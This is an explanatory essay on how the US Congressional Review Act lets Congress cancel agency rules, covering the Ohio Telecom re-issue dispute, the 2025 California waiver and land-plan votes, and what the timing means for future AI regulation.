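# The Congressional Review Act and the durability of US AI rules

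## How Congress can cancel an agency rule, and why timing matters

The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 US law, lets Congress cancel a rule soon after a federal agency issues it. If both chambers pass a joint resolution by simple majority and the president signs it, the rule is void. The agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law specifically authorizes it. Presidents signed one such resolution in the Act's first twenty years and have signed at least 42 since 2017.

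The Act covers rules on almost any subject, including artificial intelligence. Agencies can regulate AI by issuing rules under broader statutes, and such rules are easier to make and to undo than legislation. In January 2025, for example, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and for the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced models.

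### Making a rule and unmaking it

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. To make a binding rule, it usually publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments from the public. It then publishes the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip the proposal and comments for some rules, including statements of policy, rules on military and foreign affairs, and rules for which it finds "good cause" to hurry (Congressional Research Service, *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*, 2025).

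To repeal a binding rule, a later administration normally has to repeat the steps used to issue it, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court. The agency must then give a reasoned analysis for the change, address the factual findings behind the old rule, and consider the people who had come to rely on it. A new president can order agencies to withdraw rules not yet published in the Federal Register and can briefly delay others, typically for 60 days. But courts treat a suspension much like a repeal, so an agency cannot simply suspend a rule it dislikes.

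A resolution under the Act (a disapproval resolution) is itself a statute, so Congress can cancel a rule without compiling a factual record, taking comments or having to explain the change to a court.

### From submission to signature

Under section 801 of the Act, before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that audits the executive branch. Congress receives a copy of the rule, a short statement about it and the proposed effective date. GAO also receives any cost-benefit analysis.

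What counts as a rule is a wider question than it looks. The Act borrows its definition from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies work. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* gives the wording: a rule is all or part of an agency statement of "future effect designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", or one that describes the agency's organization, procedure or practice. Three kinds of rule fall outside the Act:

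- rules of particular applicability, such as a decision on one company's case;
- rules about agency management or personnel;
- rules about how an agency organizes itself or handles its business, so long as they make no substantial difference to the rights or duties of outsiders.

Guidance can meet the definition of a rule even if the agency didn't take comments on it or call it a rule. In doubtful cases, members of Congress ask GAO for a legal opinion, though in 2025 Congress acted against GAO's advice on California's vehicle standards.

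Once Congress receives the rule, three periods begin, each counted differently. A member of either chamber has 60 calendar days to introduce a disapproval resolution, not counting recesses of more than three days. The Senate has 60 session days, meaning days on which it meets, to pass the resolution by the fast-track procedure. A "major" rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, cannot take effect for at least 60 calendar days, which gives Congress a chance to act first.

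The Senate's clock alone can save a rule. In March 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a resolution against the management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument. Day 60 fell on 11 June. From then on the resolution needed 60 votes, according to *Senator Lee's Attempt to Fast-Track Attack on Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument*, a statement from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed him. Lee's own party controlled the Senate, but its leaders never scheduled a vote, and E&E News' *Congress out of time to roll back Biden-era monument plans* reported that the reason was unclear.

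Most bills in the Senate need 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so 41 senators can block them by filibuster. The fast-track procedure in Section 802 removes that requirement for disapproval resolutions. If a committee has not acted on a resolution after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can sign a petition to remove it from the committee. A senator can then move to bring it up. Debate lasts ten hours at most, nobody may offer amendments, and a simple majority passes it. A minority party with at least 30 senators can therefore force a vote that the majority would rather avoid. The House has no matching procedure, and the majority's leaders there largely decide what reaches the floor.

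The resolution is about a sentence long and names one rule. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-48* (2025), for example, names a land plan for the Miles City area of Montana. The Act fixes the resolution's wording, so Congress cannot use it to strike one clause of a rule and keep the rest. If the president vetoes the resolution, Congress can still enact it with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Once enacted, a disapproval resolution ends a rule that is already in force, and section 801 treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. Presumably the agency also loses its legal basis for penalizing past breaches. The bar on reissuing a rule in "substantially the same" form applies from the day of enactment. The Act does not define that phrase, and no court ruled on it until 2025, in a case about a telecommunications privacy rule.

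Section 805 bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. Hart-Curran (2026) reports in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* that courts have generally applied this bar as written, and that one held it could not rule even on an agency's failure to send a rule to Congress. Two federal appeals courts did agree to hear constitutional challenges to the Act, and both upheld it.

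### The lookback period

An agency that submits a rule in the autumn leaves Congress too few working days to review it before the session ends, so Section 801 provides a second review period in the next session. The cutoff is 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days before Congress adjourns its yearly session, in practice whichever date is earlier. If Congress receives a rule between that cutoff and the opening of the next session, the Act treats the rule as if it arrived on the 15th working day of the new session. The period for introducing a resolution and the Senate's 60 session days both restart on that day.

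Congress takes long breaks, so 60 working days span several months. For the session that ended in January 2025, the American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks disapproval resolutions, puts the cutoff at 16 August 2024, 140 days before the new Congress met.

The lookback period applies at every change of session, including the one halfway through a two-year Congress. It usually has little effect, because the president whose agencies wrote the rules is still in office and can veto a resolution to cancel them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that it is most powerful just after the presidency and both chambers pass to the other party. The new majority can then vote to cancel rules from the old president's last months, and the new president is willing to sign the resolution.

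Three hypothetical AI rules show how much depends on dates. Suppose the current administration's agencies issue all three, and the opposing party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2028.

If an agency issued a rule in March 2027 requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, and sent it to Congress the same week, the time for a fast-track resolution would run out later that year. The lookback period at the end of the 2027 session would not reach back to March. Even if it did, it would only open a new review in 2028, when the outgoing president could still veto a resolution. The new administration in 2029 would have to repeal the rule through ordinary rulemaking, which is slower and involves a proposal, public comments and probably a lawsuit.

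In October 2028 another agency issues a rule on how companies must secure the weights of their most capable models. If Congress follows roughly its 2024 calendar, October falls well inside the last 60 working days. The new Congress can therefore review the rule early in 2029, and the Senate has until some time in the spring to vote. A simple majority in each chamber and the new president's signature would cancel the rule, and the re-issue bar would then apply.

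The last document is guidance from 2027 on how companies should test models before they sell them abroad. The agency considers it advice and never sends it to Congress, so the 60-day period never starts. In 2029 a senator can ask GAO whether the guidance is a rule. If GAO finds that it is, Congress by its own practice treats the opinion as the missing submission, and the 60 days begin then. The new administration could also submit the guidance itself. Congress has cancelled old guidance before. GAO's list of cancelled rules includes a bulletin on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in March 2013, and President Trump signed the resolution against it in May 2018.

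So the new government can cancel the October rule and the guidance but not the March rule. The guidance, though the least formal of the three, remains open to cancellation the longest. The agency could have prevented this by sending Congress a copy of the guidance with a covering form in 2027.

The Act is much less useful to a party that controls Congress but not the presidency. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and the lookback period will give them a new chance to review rules that Trump's agencies submitted late in 2026. They can pass disapproval resolutions in the Senate without any Republican votes. But Trump can veto them all, and Dorf (2026) notes in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* that the new majorities, though large, fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. Democrats can still make him use the veto,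 as Brugger (2026) foresaw before the election in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*. Republicans did the same to President Biden, with help from a few moderate Democrats.

### The record since 1996

The counts through 2025 come from Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

| Period | Congress passed | President signed | President vetoed |
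|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 6 | 1 (Bush) | 5 (Obama) |
| Trump's first term | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Biden's term | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 2025 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

That makes 42 cancelled rules by the end of 2025, 38 of them with Trump's signature. None of the 17 vetoed resolutions became law.

Trump signed 16 resolutions in his first term. GAO's list of signing dates shows 15 in 2017 and the car-loan resolution on 21 May 2018. Hart-Curran incorrectly places all 16 in 2017.

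Presidents have signed most of these resolutions soon after a change of power. Bush signed his in March 2001, two months after he took office. Trump signed 14 in the first four months of his first term, by Ballotpedia's count, and Biden signed his three in June 2021. Those make up 18 of the first 20. In 2025 Trump signed 16 resolutions by 20 June. He signed six more in December, all against decisions about federal land, at a point in the term when the Act had usually been little used.

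Congress has kept using the Act since then. On 27 April 2026, Trump signed a resolution against a 2023 order that had closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to mineral leasing (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026). That brings the total to at least 43. On 3 December 2026, a month before Republicans lose their majority, the Senate passed a House resolution against federal approval of California's pollution limits for ships in port (Stone, *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, LAist, 2026). The vote was 51 to 46, with no Democrat in favor and two Republicans against (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). A filibuster would have blocked an ordinary bill with 51 supporters, but this resolution went on to the president. A similar resolution, on California's standards for harbor craft, was on the Senate's floor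 list the same day (Newsroom America, *Congressional Review Resolution Targets EPA Decision on California Harbor Craft Rules*, 2026).

### Racing the calendar

An administration near the end of its term knows that a single vote in each chamber could cancel any rule it submits in its last months. It does not know exactly when this period begins, because the cutoff depends on when Congress adjourns, and Congress may add or drop working days until the end. It is therefore prudent for agencies to finish rules well before the earliest likely cutoff, which in an election year means by spring or early summer.

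Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Will Use Rule-Killing Tool in 2025* (2024) described the Biden administration's rush to shield its rules from the Act, and the list of rules Congress later cancelled suggests that the rush worked. Of the 22 rules cancelled in 2025, nine were land decisions and California waivers, which came before Congress by unusual routes. The other 13 were ordinary regulations, all of which appeared between 3 September 2024 and 21 January 2025, so none dated from the spring of 2024.

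The cutoff partly explains this, since the Senate had no fast-track procedure for older rules. But it was a real limit, and some rules fell very close to it. The Interior Department listed the longfin smelt, a fish of San Francisco Bay, as endangered on 30 July 2024, 17 days before the cutoff. The House voted in 2025 to cancel the listing anyway. The American Action Forum's tracker marks the rule as outside the lookback period, and GAO's list of rules cancelled that year does not include it.

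An agency that finishes its rules early to stay clear of the Act gives up time for making new ones. The period from 16 August to the inauguration on 20 January is 157 days, about a tenth of a presidential term. The agency has fewer months to collect evidence, and it may have to shorten the comment period or answer the comments in haste. Critics of last-minute rulemaking have long complained that rushed rules are worse, according to the Congressional Research Service, and an earlier deadline moves the rush from January to the spring. A thin record is also a legal weakness, because a court can strike down a rule when the agency has not connected the facts it found to the choice it made. An AI rule hurried out in April to escape Congress may therefore be easier to overturn in court.

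## A privacy rule cancelled in 2017 and partly reissued in 2024

Finishing a rule early lowers the risk that Congress will cancel it, but when Congress does cancel one, the agency must work out what it may issue instead. The fullest test of the ban on reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form is *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, a dispute about how telephone companies must report data breaches. Three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, ruled for the FCC in August 2025. In July 2026 the court threw out their decision so that all its active judges could rehear the case.

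### From the 2016 order to the 2024 rule

Since 2007, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required telephone companies to report breaches of calling data, meaning records of how a customer uses the service and what appears on the bill. In 2015 it classified broadband internet access as a telecommunications service, which brought internet providers under the privacy law that already applied to telephone companies. In 2016 it issued an order on internet customers' privacy that covered what companies had to tell customers about the data they collected, when they needed consent to use it, and how they had to secure it. The order also rewrote the breach rules and extended them from calling data to personal data in general.

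President Trump signed a resolution against the order on 3 April 2017 (Public Law 115-22), and the FCC put the 2007 breach rules back. In January 2023 it proposed new ones and asked the public whether the resolution stood in the way. The commissioners adopted them that December by three votes to two, and the final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 12 February 2024. It dealt only with breach reporting. The opinions in the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025) describe all three versions:

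| | 2007 | 2016 (cancelled) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Calling data | Calling data and anything linkable to a person or device | Calling data and listed kinds of personal data |
| Accidental disclosure | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unless an employee acts in good faith and nobody misuses the data |
| Federal agencies to notify | FBI, Secret Service | FBI, Secret Service, FCC | FBI, Secret Service, FCC |
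| Deadline for telling customers | None | 30 days | 30 days |

The 2024 rule is much closer to the cancelled 2016 rule than to the 2007 one, but it defines personal data more narrowly than the 2016 rule did. The 2016 definition covered a leaked list of email addresses, while the 2024 definition covers an email address only if the leak also includes a password or another way into the account.

Brendan Carr, one of the two commissioners who voted no, argued that the FCC was reissuing what Congress had cancelled. Trade groups for the wireless, cable and broadband industries made the same argument in court, along with business associations from Ohio and Texas.

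### The panel's decision

All three judges held that section 805, which bars courts from reviewing any action "under" the Act, did not apply. The FCC had issued the rule under its powers in communications law, not under the Act, so a court could check whether the rule broke the re-issue bar. If the judges had read section 805 the other way, companies could not have enforced the bar in court, and Congress would have had to pass a new resolution each time an agency ignored an old one.

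The judges then split two to one. Judge Jane Stranch, writing for the majority, began with the Act's definition of a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. Both the 2016 order and the breach provisions inside it fit that definition, so it doesn't settle which of them to compare with the 2024 rule. The majority chose the entire order because the 2017 resolution used the order's title and place in the Federal Register to identify the rule. The order imposed a broad set of privacy duties on internet providers, while the 2024 rule covers only breach reporting, so the majority concluded that they were not substantially the same.

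Judge Richard Griffin dissented. He reasoned that when Congress cancels an order, it cancels every rule in that order, so a court should compare the old breach provisions with the new ones. Otherwise, an agency that lost an order containing rules A, B, C and D could reissue A and B in one order and C and D in another.

The majority replied that Congress could prevent this by writing more specific resolutions. Griffin's argument seems stronger because, as he pointed out, Congress cannot strike single clauses, and the agency decides how much to put into one submission.

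The majority's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if every part of a cancelled order counts as a cancelled rule, the agency may permanently lose even uncontroversial parts, such as definitions. Griffin doubted that a definition would always count as a rule, and said that Congress could restore the agency's power by passing a law. But senators could filibuster such a law, which they could not do to the resolution that took the power away.

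The majority also held that the FCC would win even under Griffin's comparison. Unlike the 2016 order's breach provisions, the 2024 rule covers relay services, which let people with hearing or speech disabilities use the telephone. It also gives companies more freedom over what they tell customers and contains the good-faith exception. Griffin called the differences minor and technical. In this part of its opinion, the majority did not mention the narrower definition of personal data, which is arguably the largest difference. Griffin's dissent reprints a table from the challengers' brief that labels both versions "PII" (personally identifiable information).

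The panel therefore read the ban on reissuing rules narrowly, which leaves agencies more room to reissue them. *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (Guillén, 2026) describes the ruling in opposite terms, as backing an "expansive read" of the ban.

### The rehearing

Two dozen Republican members of Congress and 22 Republican state attorneys general wanted the court to revisit the ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Lawmakers, Attorneys General Want More Expansive Congressional Review Act* (2025). On 31 July 2026 a majority of the court's active judges voted to do so. Under the court's rules, that vote automatically vacated the panel's decision, according to the order in the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026). The panel's interpretation is no longer binding, though its reasoning may still persuade other judges.

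The challengers mainly make Griffin's argument. Their lawyer, Roman Martinez, repeated the example of rules A to D and added that both FCC rules require notice of the same kind of breach, on the same timeline and with the same basic message. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Sixth Circuit to Vindicate the Congressional Review Act* (2026) compares the FCC to a ten-year-old who is told not to eat a pie and then eats two or three slices.

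Carr, who had voted against the rule, was now chairman of the FCC, and the agency had been reviewing the rule since September 2025, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Telecom Industry Groups to Sixth Circuit*. The FCC still opposed a rehearing. In the agency's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), government lawyers called the dispute one of degree. They wrote that both sides agree an agency may not reenact a cancelled rule, and that Congress can always disapprove the new rule too or take away the agency's authority by statute.

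The dates weaken that last argument. The FCC published its rule in February 2024, when President Biden could have vetoed a resolution against it. By the time Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency, the rule was about six months too old for the lookback period. Congress could still have passed an ordinary bill, but the Senate minority could have blocked it.

The government had a stronger argument about precedent. The challengers had called the panel's decision the first to address the re-issue bar directly, and the FCC's lawyers agreed that this was mostly true. The partial exception was a 2022 hunting case, *Safari Club International v. Haaland*, in which the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the cancellation of a broad rule did not bar a narrower one. In *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Max Sarinsky says that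 agencies under both parties have also compared whole rules and have kept some provisions from cancelled ones. He argues that a vote against a package is weak evidence of what Congress thought of each provision, since a large rule may contain provisions that no member disliked or even noticed. The privacy group EPIC (2024) had warned the panel that the challengers' reading would create permanent gaps in regulation. Congress has cancelled many more rules since then, so those gaps could now be large.

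The full court heard argument in October 2026, and *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (Neenan, 2026) reports that both sides faced tough questions. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Even when the court rules, it may not settle the meaning of the bar. The challengers also argue that communications law gives the FCC no power over breaches of general personal data, and the judges could strike down the rule on that ground alone. They could also uphold it on the panel's alternative ground, that the two sets of breach provisions differ enough to avoid the bar. If the FCC repealed the rule first, the case might end without a decision.

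### What could come back

Suppose an agency requires AI developers to report large training runs, test their models for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, and Congress cancels the rule. Some years later, a new administration issues a rule with only the incident reporting requirement.

If courts compare whole rules, the agency can reissue that part word for word, because the new rule omits two of the three original duties. A new rule that kept testing and incident reporting and dropped only the reports on training runs would be a harder case. The panel's dictionary definition of "substantially" ("to a great extent or degree") does not specify how much an agency has to leave out.

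If courts compare provision by provision, the agency can't reissue the same text, but it could try again with different terms. For example, it could replace a cancelled rule that gave developers 72 hours to report any failure that might have caused serious harm with one that gives them 15 days and covers only actual injuries. The panel's majority would probably have accepted that as a different rule. Griffin might have too, since the similarities he relied on included the deadline and the events that companies had to report. But if 72 hours was the right deadline, the agency would be adopting a worse rule to satisfy the Act.

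The broadest reading would bar any new rule on the same subject, so the agency could not require incident reports at all until Congress passed a law allowing it. Neither side in *Ohio Telecom* asks for this, and it fits the text poorly, since the Act bars only rules that are substantially the same. Still, a cautious agency may avoid the subject entirely, because it could spend years on a new rule that a court then finds too similar to the old one.

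Workplace ergonomics may be an example. In 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. Congress cancelled it in March 2001, in the first successful use of the Act, and OSHA has never issued a replacement. The employment law firm Ogletree described a redesigned standard as legally defensible only after the panel's 2025 decision, which the court has since vacated. The bar is probably not the only reason for OSHA's inaction, since employers fought the original standard hard and some later administrations did not want to revive it. But even a willing administration would have had to start without knowing what the bar allowed.

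### One broad rule or several narrow ones

The agency in the AI example could have issued its three requirements as three separate rules. Congress would then have needed three resolutions to cancel them all, each with its own debate and votes. Members who disliked mandatory testing could have cancelled that rule and left incident reporting alone. When all three requirements are in one rule, opposition to testing can lead Congress to cancel the other two as well. Agencies often include a clause saying that if a court strikes down one part of a rule, the rest should survive, but the clause doesn't help when a resolution cancels the whole rule.

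Separate rules also let the agency finish the easiest one early. It might complete an incident-reporting rule before the lookback cutoff while officials were still arguing about how to test for dangerous capabilities.

Separate rules take more work and are less coherent. Each needs its own proposal, comment period and evidence, and opponents can challenge each one in court. The rules may also depend on each other. If the other two use the training-run rule's definition of an advanced model, cancelling that rule leaves them without a definition.

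The bar on reissuing cancelled rules complicates the choice between a broad rule and a narrow one. Under the panel's reading, a broad rule is easier to lose, but the agency can more easily reissue it in pieces. If Congress cancels a narrow rule that contains only incident reporting, that provision is the whole rule, so the agency must change its substance before trying again. Under Griffin's reading, the broad rule loses this advantage because cancelling it bars the agency from reissuing any of its three parts.

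Until the courts settle the question, an agency has good reason to put the requirement it most wants to keep in a separate rule and finish that rule first. It can combine its other requirements if they depend on each other, but it then risks losing them together. The same uncertainty applies to the decisions on California's vehicle standards that Congress cancelled in 2025.

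## California's vehicle waivers and federal land plans: how the Act's reach grew in 2025

Congress cancelled 22 agency actions in 2025, including nine that agencies had not sent to Congress when they issued them. Three of the nine were federal approvals of California's vehicle standards, and six were plans for federal land. A new administration submitted the California approvals, which its predecessor had issued, while members of Congress asked GAO to declare the land plans rules. Either method can expose an action to cancellation many years after it was issued.

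### Three waivers for California

The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards. The exception is California, which had unusually dirty air and began regulating early. It may set its own standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Other states may then copy those standards, and 17 have, according to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026).

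President Biden's EPA granted California three vehicle waivers, one in 2023 and two in January 2025. One of them covered the state's plan to require all new cars to have zero emissions by 2035. EPA sent none of them to Congress because it had long treated a waiver as an order, meaning a decision on one applicant's request, and the Act covers rules but not orders. GAO agreed in 2023 that such waivers fell outside the Act.

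The Trump administration submitted all three in February 2025. GAO repeated its opinion, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, reached the same conclusion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Senators usually follow the parliamentarian's advice. If they had done so here, each resolution would have needed 60 votes.

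### The votes of 21 May 2025

Republicans changed the procedure while the Senate was considering a different resolution, against a safety standard for hydrogen vehicles. According to Legilist, a bill-tracking site, Majority Leader John Thune raised two points of order, which are claims about how the chamber's rules apply.

Thune first asked whether senators could raise points of order under the Act. One clause of Section 802 waives them, but another provides for appeals from the presiding officer's rulings, and he argued that the two conflict. The presiding officer put the question to the Senate, which voted 51 to 46 to allow points of order. A simple majority could then decide which resolutions qualify for the fast-track procedure.

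Thune's second question was about exactly that. By the same margin, the Senate decided that a resolution qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- it meets all the requirements of section 802;
- GAO has issued a legal decision that the agency action is a rule.

The first condition allowed the waiver resolutions to proceed. Section 802 governs when and how members may act on a rule that an agency has submitted. Thune's wording omits section 804, which defines a rule, so Republicans could treat EPA's submission as sufficient regardless of GAO's view. The second condition covers actions that no agency has submitted, such as the land plans.

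The Senate did not vote that waivers are rules, and an action that meets neither condition still gets no fast-track procedure. But an administration can meet the first condition without anyone's agreement, by submitting an action that a predecessor did not submit. The administration did this again with an order on Minnesota forest land. GAO gave no opinion on the order, and Congress cancelled it in April 2026.

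The Senate then passed the three waiver resolutions, and Trump signed them on 12 June 2025. The re-issue bar now applies to EPA's approvals. The Sixth Circuit panel's method of comparing whole rules would probably not help the agency much, because each waiver approves a single program rather than a package that could be split up. California may have to write different standards before a future EPA can approve them.

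### Older waivers and the courts

Exactly a year later, EPA sent Congress four more waivers. Three cover greenhouse gases from cars and light trucks, and the oldest dates from 2009. The fourth covers small engines such as those in lawn mowers (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). The car standards stopped tightening with model year 2025 but still apply to later models. EPA later added two decisions on harbor pollution, one on ships at berth and the other on harbor craft such as tugboats.

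California sued over the 2025 cancellations, and that case was still pending in September 2026. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the state won a preliminary injunction on 2 September in a separate suit over the four older waivers. Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal trial court in Washington, ordered EPA to do everything within its control to return matters to how they stood before June.

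EPA had argued that section 805 bars courts from hearing such disputes. At a hearing in August, Howell had doubted whether she could hear the case, but worried that agencies could decide "willy-nilly" what was a rule and what was an order (Guillén (2026), in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). Under her ruling, if EPA had reclassified the waivers, that was a new action that a court could review; otherwise, its administrator might have sent Congress misleading reports.

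But an injunction against EPA does not bind the Senate. When the Senate took up the decision on ships at berth on 2 December 2026, Senator Alex Padilla of California objected that it did not qualify for the fast-track procedure because a federal judge had ruled twice that year that these approvals were orders. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, replied that the Senate decides what counts as a rule, and that the administration had submitted this decision as one. The Senate set aside Padilla's objection by 52 to 47, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026).

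The Senate passed the resolution the next day, and Stone expected California to sue if the president signed it. Governor Gavin Newsom said a court had already found EPA's submission of both harbor decisions unlawful (Newsroom America, *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules*, 2026).

California's chances are probably better before a resolution becomes law than after. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures, and courts rarely examine how Congress passed a statute that the president has signed. Congress can also revoke a waiver by ordinary legislation, so the state has to show that a flaw in EPA's submission invalidates a law that both chambers passed.

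### The land plans and GAO's role

The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, writes plans that determine where companies may mine or drill on federal land and which areas it will protect. It had not regarded these plans as rules under the Act. Beginning in the summer of 2025, congressional Republicans asked GAO whether six plans from the Biden years, the oldest from 2022, were rules. GAO found that all six were, and Congress cancelled them all.

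The Act doesn't give GAO this role, and GAO's opinions start the 60-day periods only by congressional custom. The Act also sets no deadline for asking GAO, so a member of Congress can presumably ask about any action since 1996 that an agency didn't submit.

In *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (The Regulatory Review, September 2026), Jones and Richard Revesz, who headed the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, counted GAO's opinions on whether an action was a rule. The middle columns show Republicans' requests about the previous, Democratic administration's actions.

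| Period | All opinions | Republican requests about the previous administration | Found to be rules | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 15 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Biden's term | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trump's second term, to September 2026 | 25 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Before 2017, GAO had given only one opinion on an unsubmitted action from a previous administration, and no member of Congress introduced a resolution afterwards. Democrats did not use this approach when they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2021 and 2022. Republicans led the requests for 30 of the 31 opinions under Biden, but those covered his own agencies' actions, so he could veto any resolution that followed.

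In Trump's second term, Democrats have done much the same. They obtained ten GAO opinions on his agencies' actions, and in seven GAO concluded that the action was a rule. Members introduced resolutions against four of those seven. Only one resolution had reached a vote by September. It opposed a Department of Health and Human Services policy that limited public comment, and it failed in the Senate, 50 to 50, although three Republicans supported it.

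Across those ten requests and the 18 Republican ones in the table, GAO found a rule in 22 of 28 cases. Members presumably ask about the documents most likely to be rules, so the rate for all agency guidance may be lower.

### When to ask GAO

Jones and Revesz advise an opposition party to wait until it controls both chambers and the presidency before asking GAO whether a sitting president's unsubmitted actions are rules. If it asks sooner and GAO finds that an action is a rule, the 60-day window for the fast-track procedure runs out while that president can still veto a resolution. An early request can therefore protect the action from a later Congress.

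Waiting leaves the policy in force, perhaps for years, but asking early will seldom remove it, because a president is unlikely to sign a resolution against his own agencies. By waiting, the party mainly misses the chance for a public vote. Such a vote can be valuable when a policy is unpopular, and the 50–50 result shows that some members of the president's party may vote against him. Democrats will also gain more from these votes after January 2027, when they control both chambers.

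The advice also depends on nobody else starting the review period. While the president is still in office to veto a resolution, an agency can submit its own guidance, or one of his allies in Congress can ask GAO about it. The opposition may not win the presidency and both chambers at the next election, or the one after that. By the time it does, companies may have built their business around the policy, and some of its effects may be irreversible.

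The advice seems sound if a later government could still usefully cancel the policy. It is weaker when a close vote might persuade the agency to back down, or when most of the harm will happen before the next presidential term.

### Control by Congress or unsettled rules

Larkin, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes a strong case for a broad reading of the Act in *The Return of the Congressional Review Act* (2024). He argues that unelected officials now write much of the country's law, so elected members of Congress should be able to review it, even when it takes the form of a memo or a letter. Small businesses often obey an agency's informal view because they can't afford to contest it in court. And if an agency could escape review by not submitting a rule, it would benefit from breaking the Act. By some estimates, agencies have failed to submit thousands of rules.

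Critics reply that this puts old decisions in legal doubt. If a land plan is a rule, the Act required the bureau to submit it before it took effect, so other unsubmitted plans may never have taken effect lawfully. The Regulatory Review warns that this could disrupt existing oil and gas leases, and lawyers have begun to use the argument in court. Larkin would accept the legal premise, since he believes an unsubmitted rule is not in effect. But the disruption could also harm companies that relied on the plans and had no say in whether the bureau submitted them.

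The other main criticism is that the waiver votes weakened the filibuster. Thune acknowledged that danger early in 2025 before changing his position. If a majority can overrule the parliamentarian whenever an agency calls something a rule, the 60-vote threshold protects fewer past decisions, and a Democratic majority could use the same precedent.

The defenders' argument fits the land plans better than the waivers. A land plan governs future use by anyone, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a rule, and GAO has consistently treated such plans as rules. The waivers are harder to defend, because EPA had treated them as orders for decades and both of Congress's usual advisers agreed. There is still some case for reviewing them, since a decision on California's request can shape what carmakers sell in 17 other states. But Congress could have amended the Act to cover such decisions.

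### Whether to submit AI guidance

Much of what agencies say about AI may come as guidance, policy statements or memoranda. An agency might explain how existing law applies to automated hiring, or list the tests it expects developers to run on a new model. It can revise these documents quickly as the technology changes, but many would count as rules under the Act, and Congress could cancel them for as long as the agency has not submitted them.

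The Act's exceptions offer only partial protection. A memorandum about how an agency's own staff use AI might count as internal management, but one that changed what AI vendors must do to win federal contracts might not. A decision about one company's model would normally be an order rather than a rule, but since the May 2025 votes, a later administration could submit it as a rule and ask its allies in the Senate to treat it as one.

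Submitting guidance to Congress takes little effort, and the best time to do it is well before the lookback period, while a friendly president can veto any disapproval resolution. Guidance submitted later can still be overturned, but only during the first few months of the next Congress.

Submitting guidance to Congress carries risks. It draws attention to a document that Congress might have overlooked, and 30 senators can force a vote on it. Opponents may also argue in court that the agency has admitted the guidance is binding and should have taken comments first. Howell's ruling gives that argument some support, because she wrote that EPA "cannot say one thing to Congress while ignoring any consequence" of the new label. But an agency has a good answer, because the Act's definition of a rule includes statements that merely interpret law or policy. The agency can say in the submission that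 the guidance is a rule for the purposes of the Act and creates no new legal duties.

A new administration can usually withdraw guidance without Congress or public comment, even if the agency has submitted it to Congress. But submission makes it much harder for Congress to cancel the guidance and trigger the re-issue bar, which would limit what later administrations could put in its place. An agency should therefore submit any AI guidance that companies will spend money to follow, or that it may later want to turn into a binding rule. It has less reason to submit a routine answer to a technical question, which a later administration could easily rewrite in different terms.

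The line between an announcement and a rule has already come up in AI policy, in a GAO opinion on export controls.

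## The AI Diffusion Rule, from issue to repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. Congress never cancelled the rule, so the re-issue bar does not apply to anything in it.

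### What the rule required

The rule extended license requirements for advanced AI chips worldwide. Exceptions let 18 close allies buy chips with few limits, while most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations unless the developer had published the weights.

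BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

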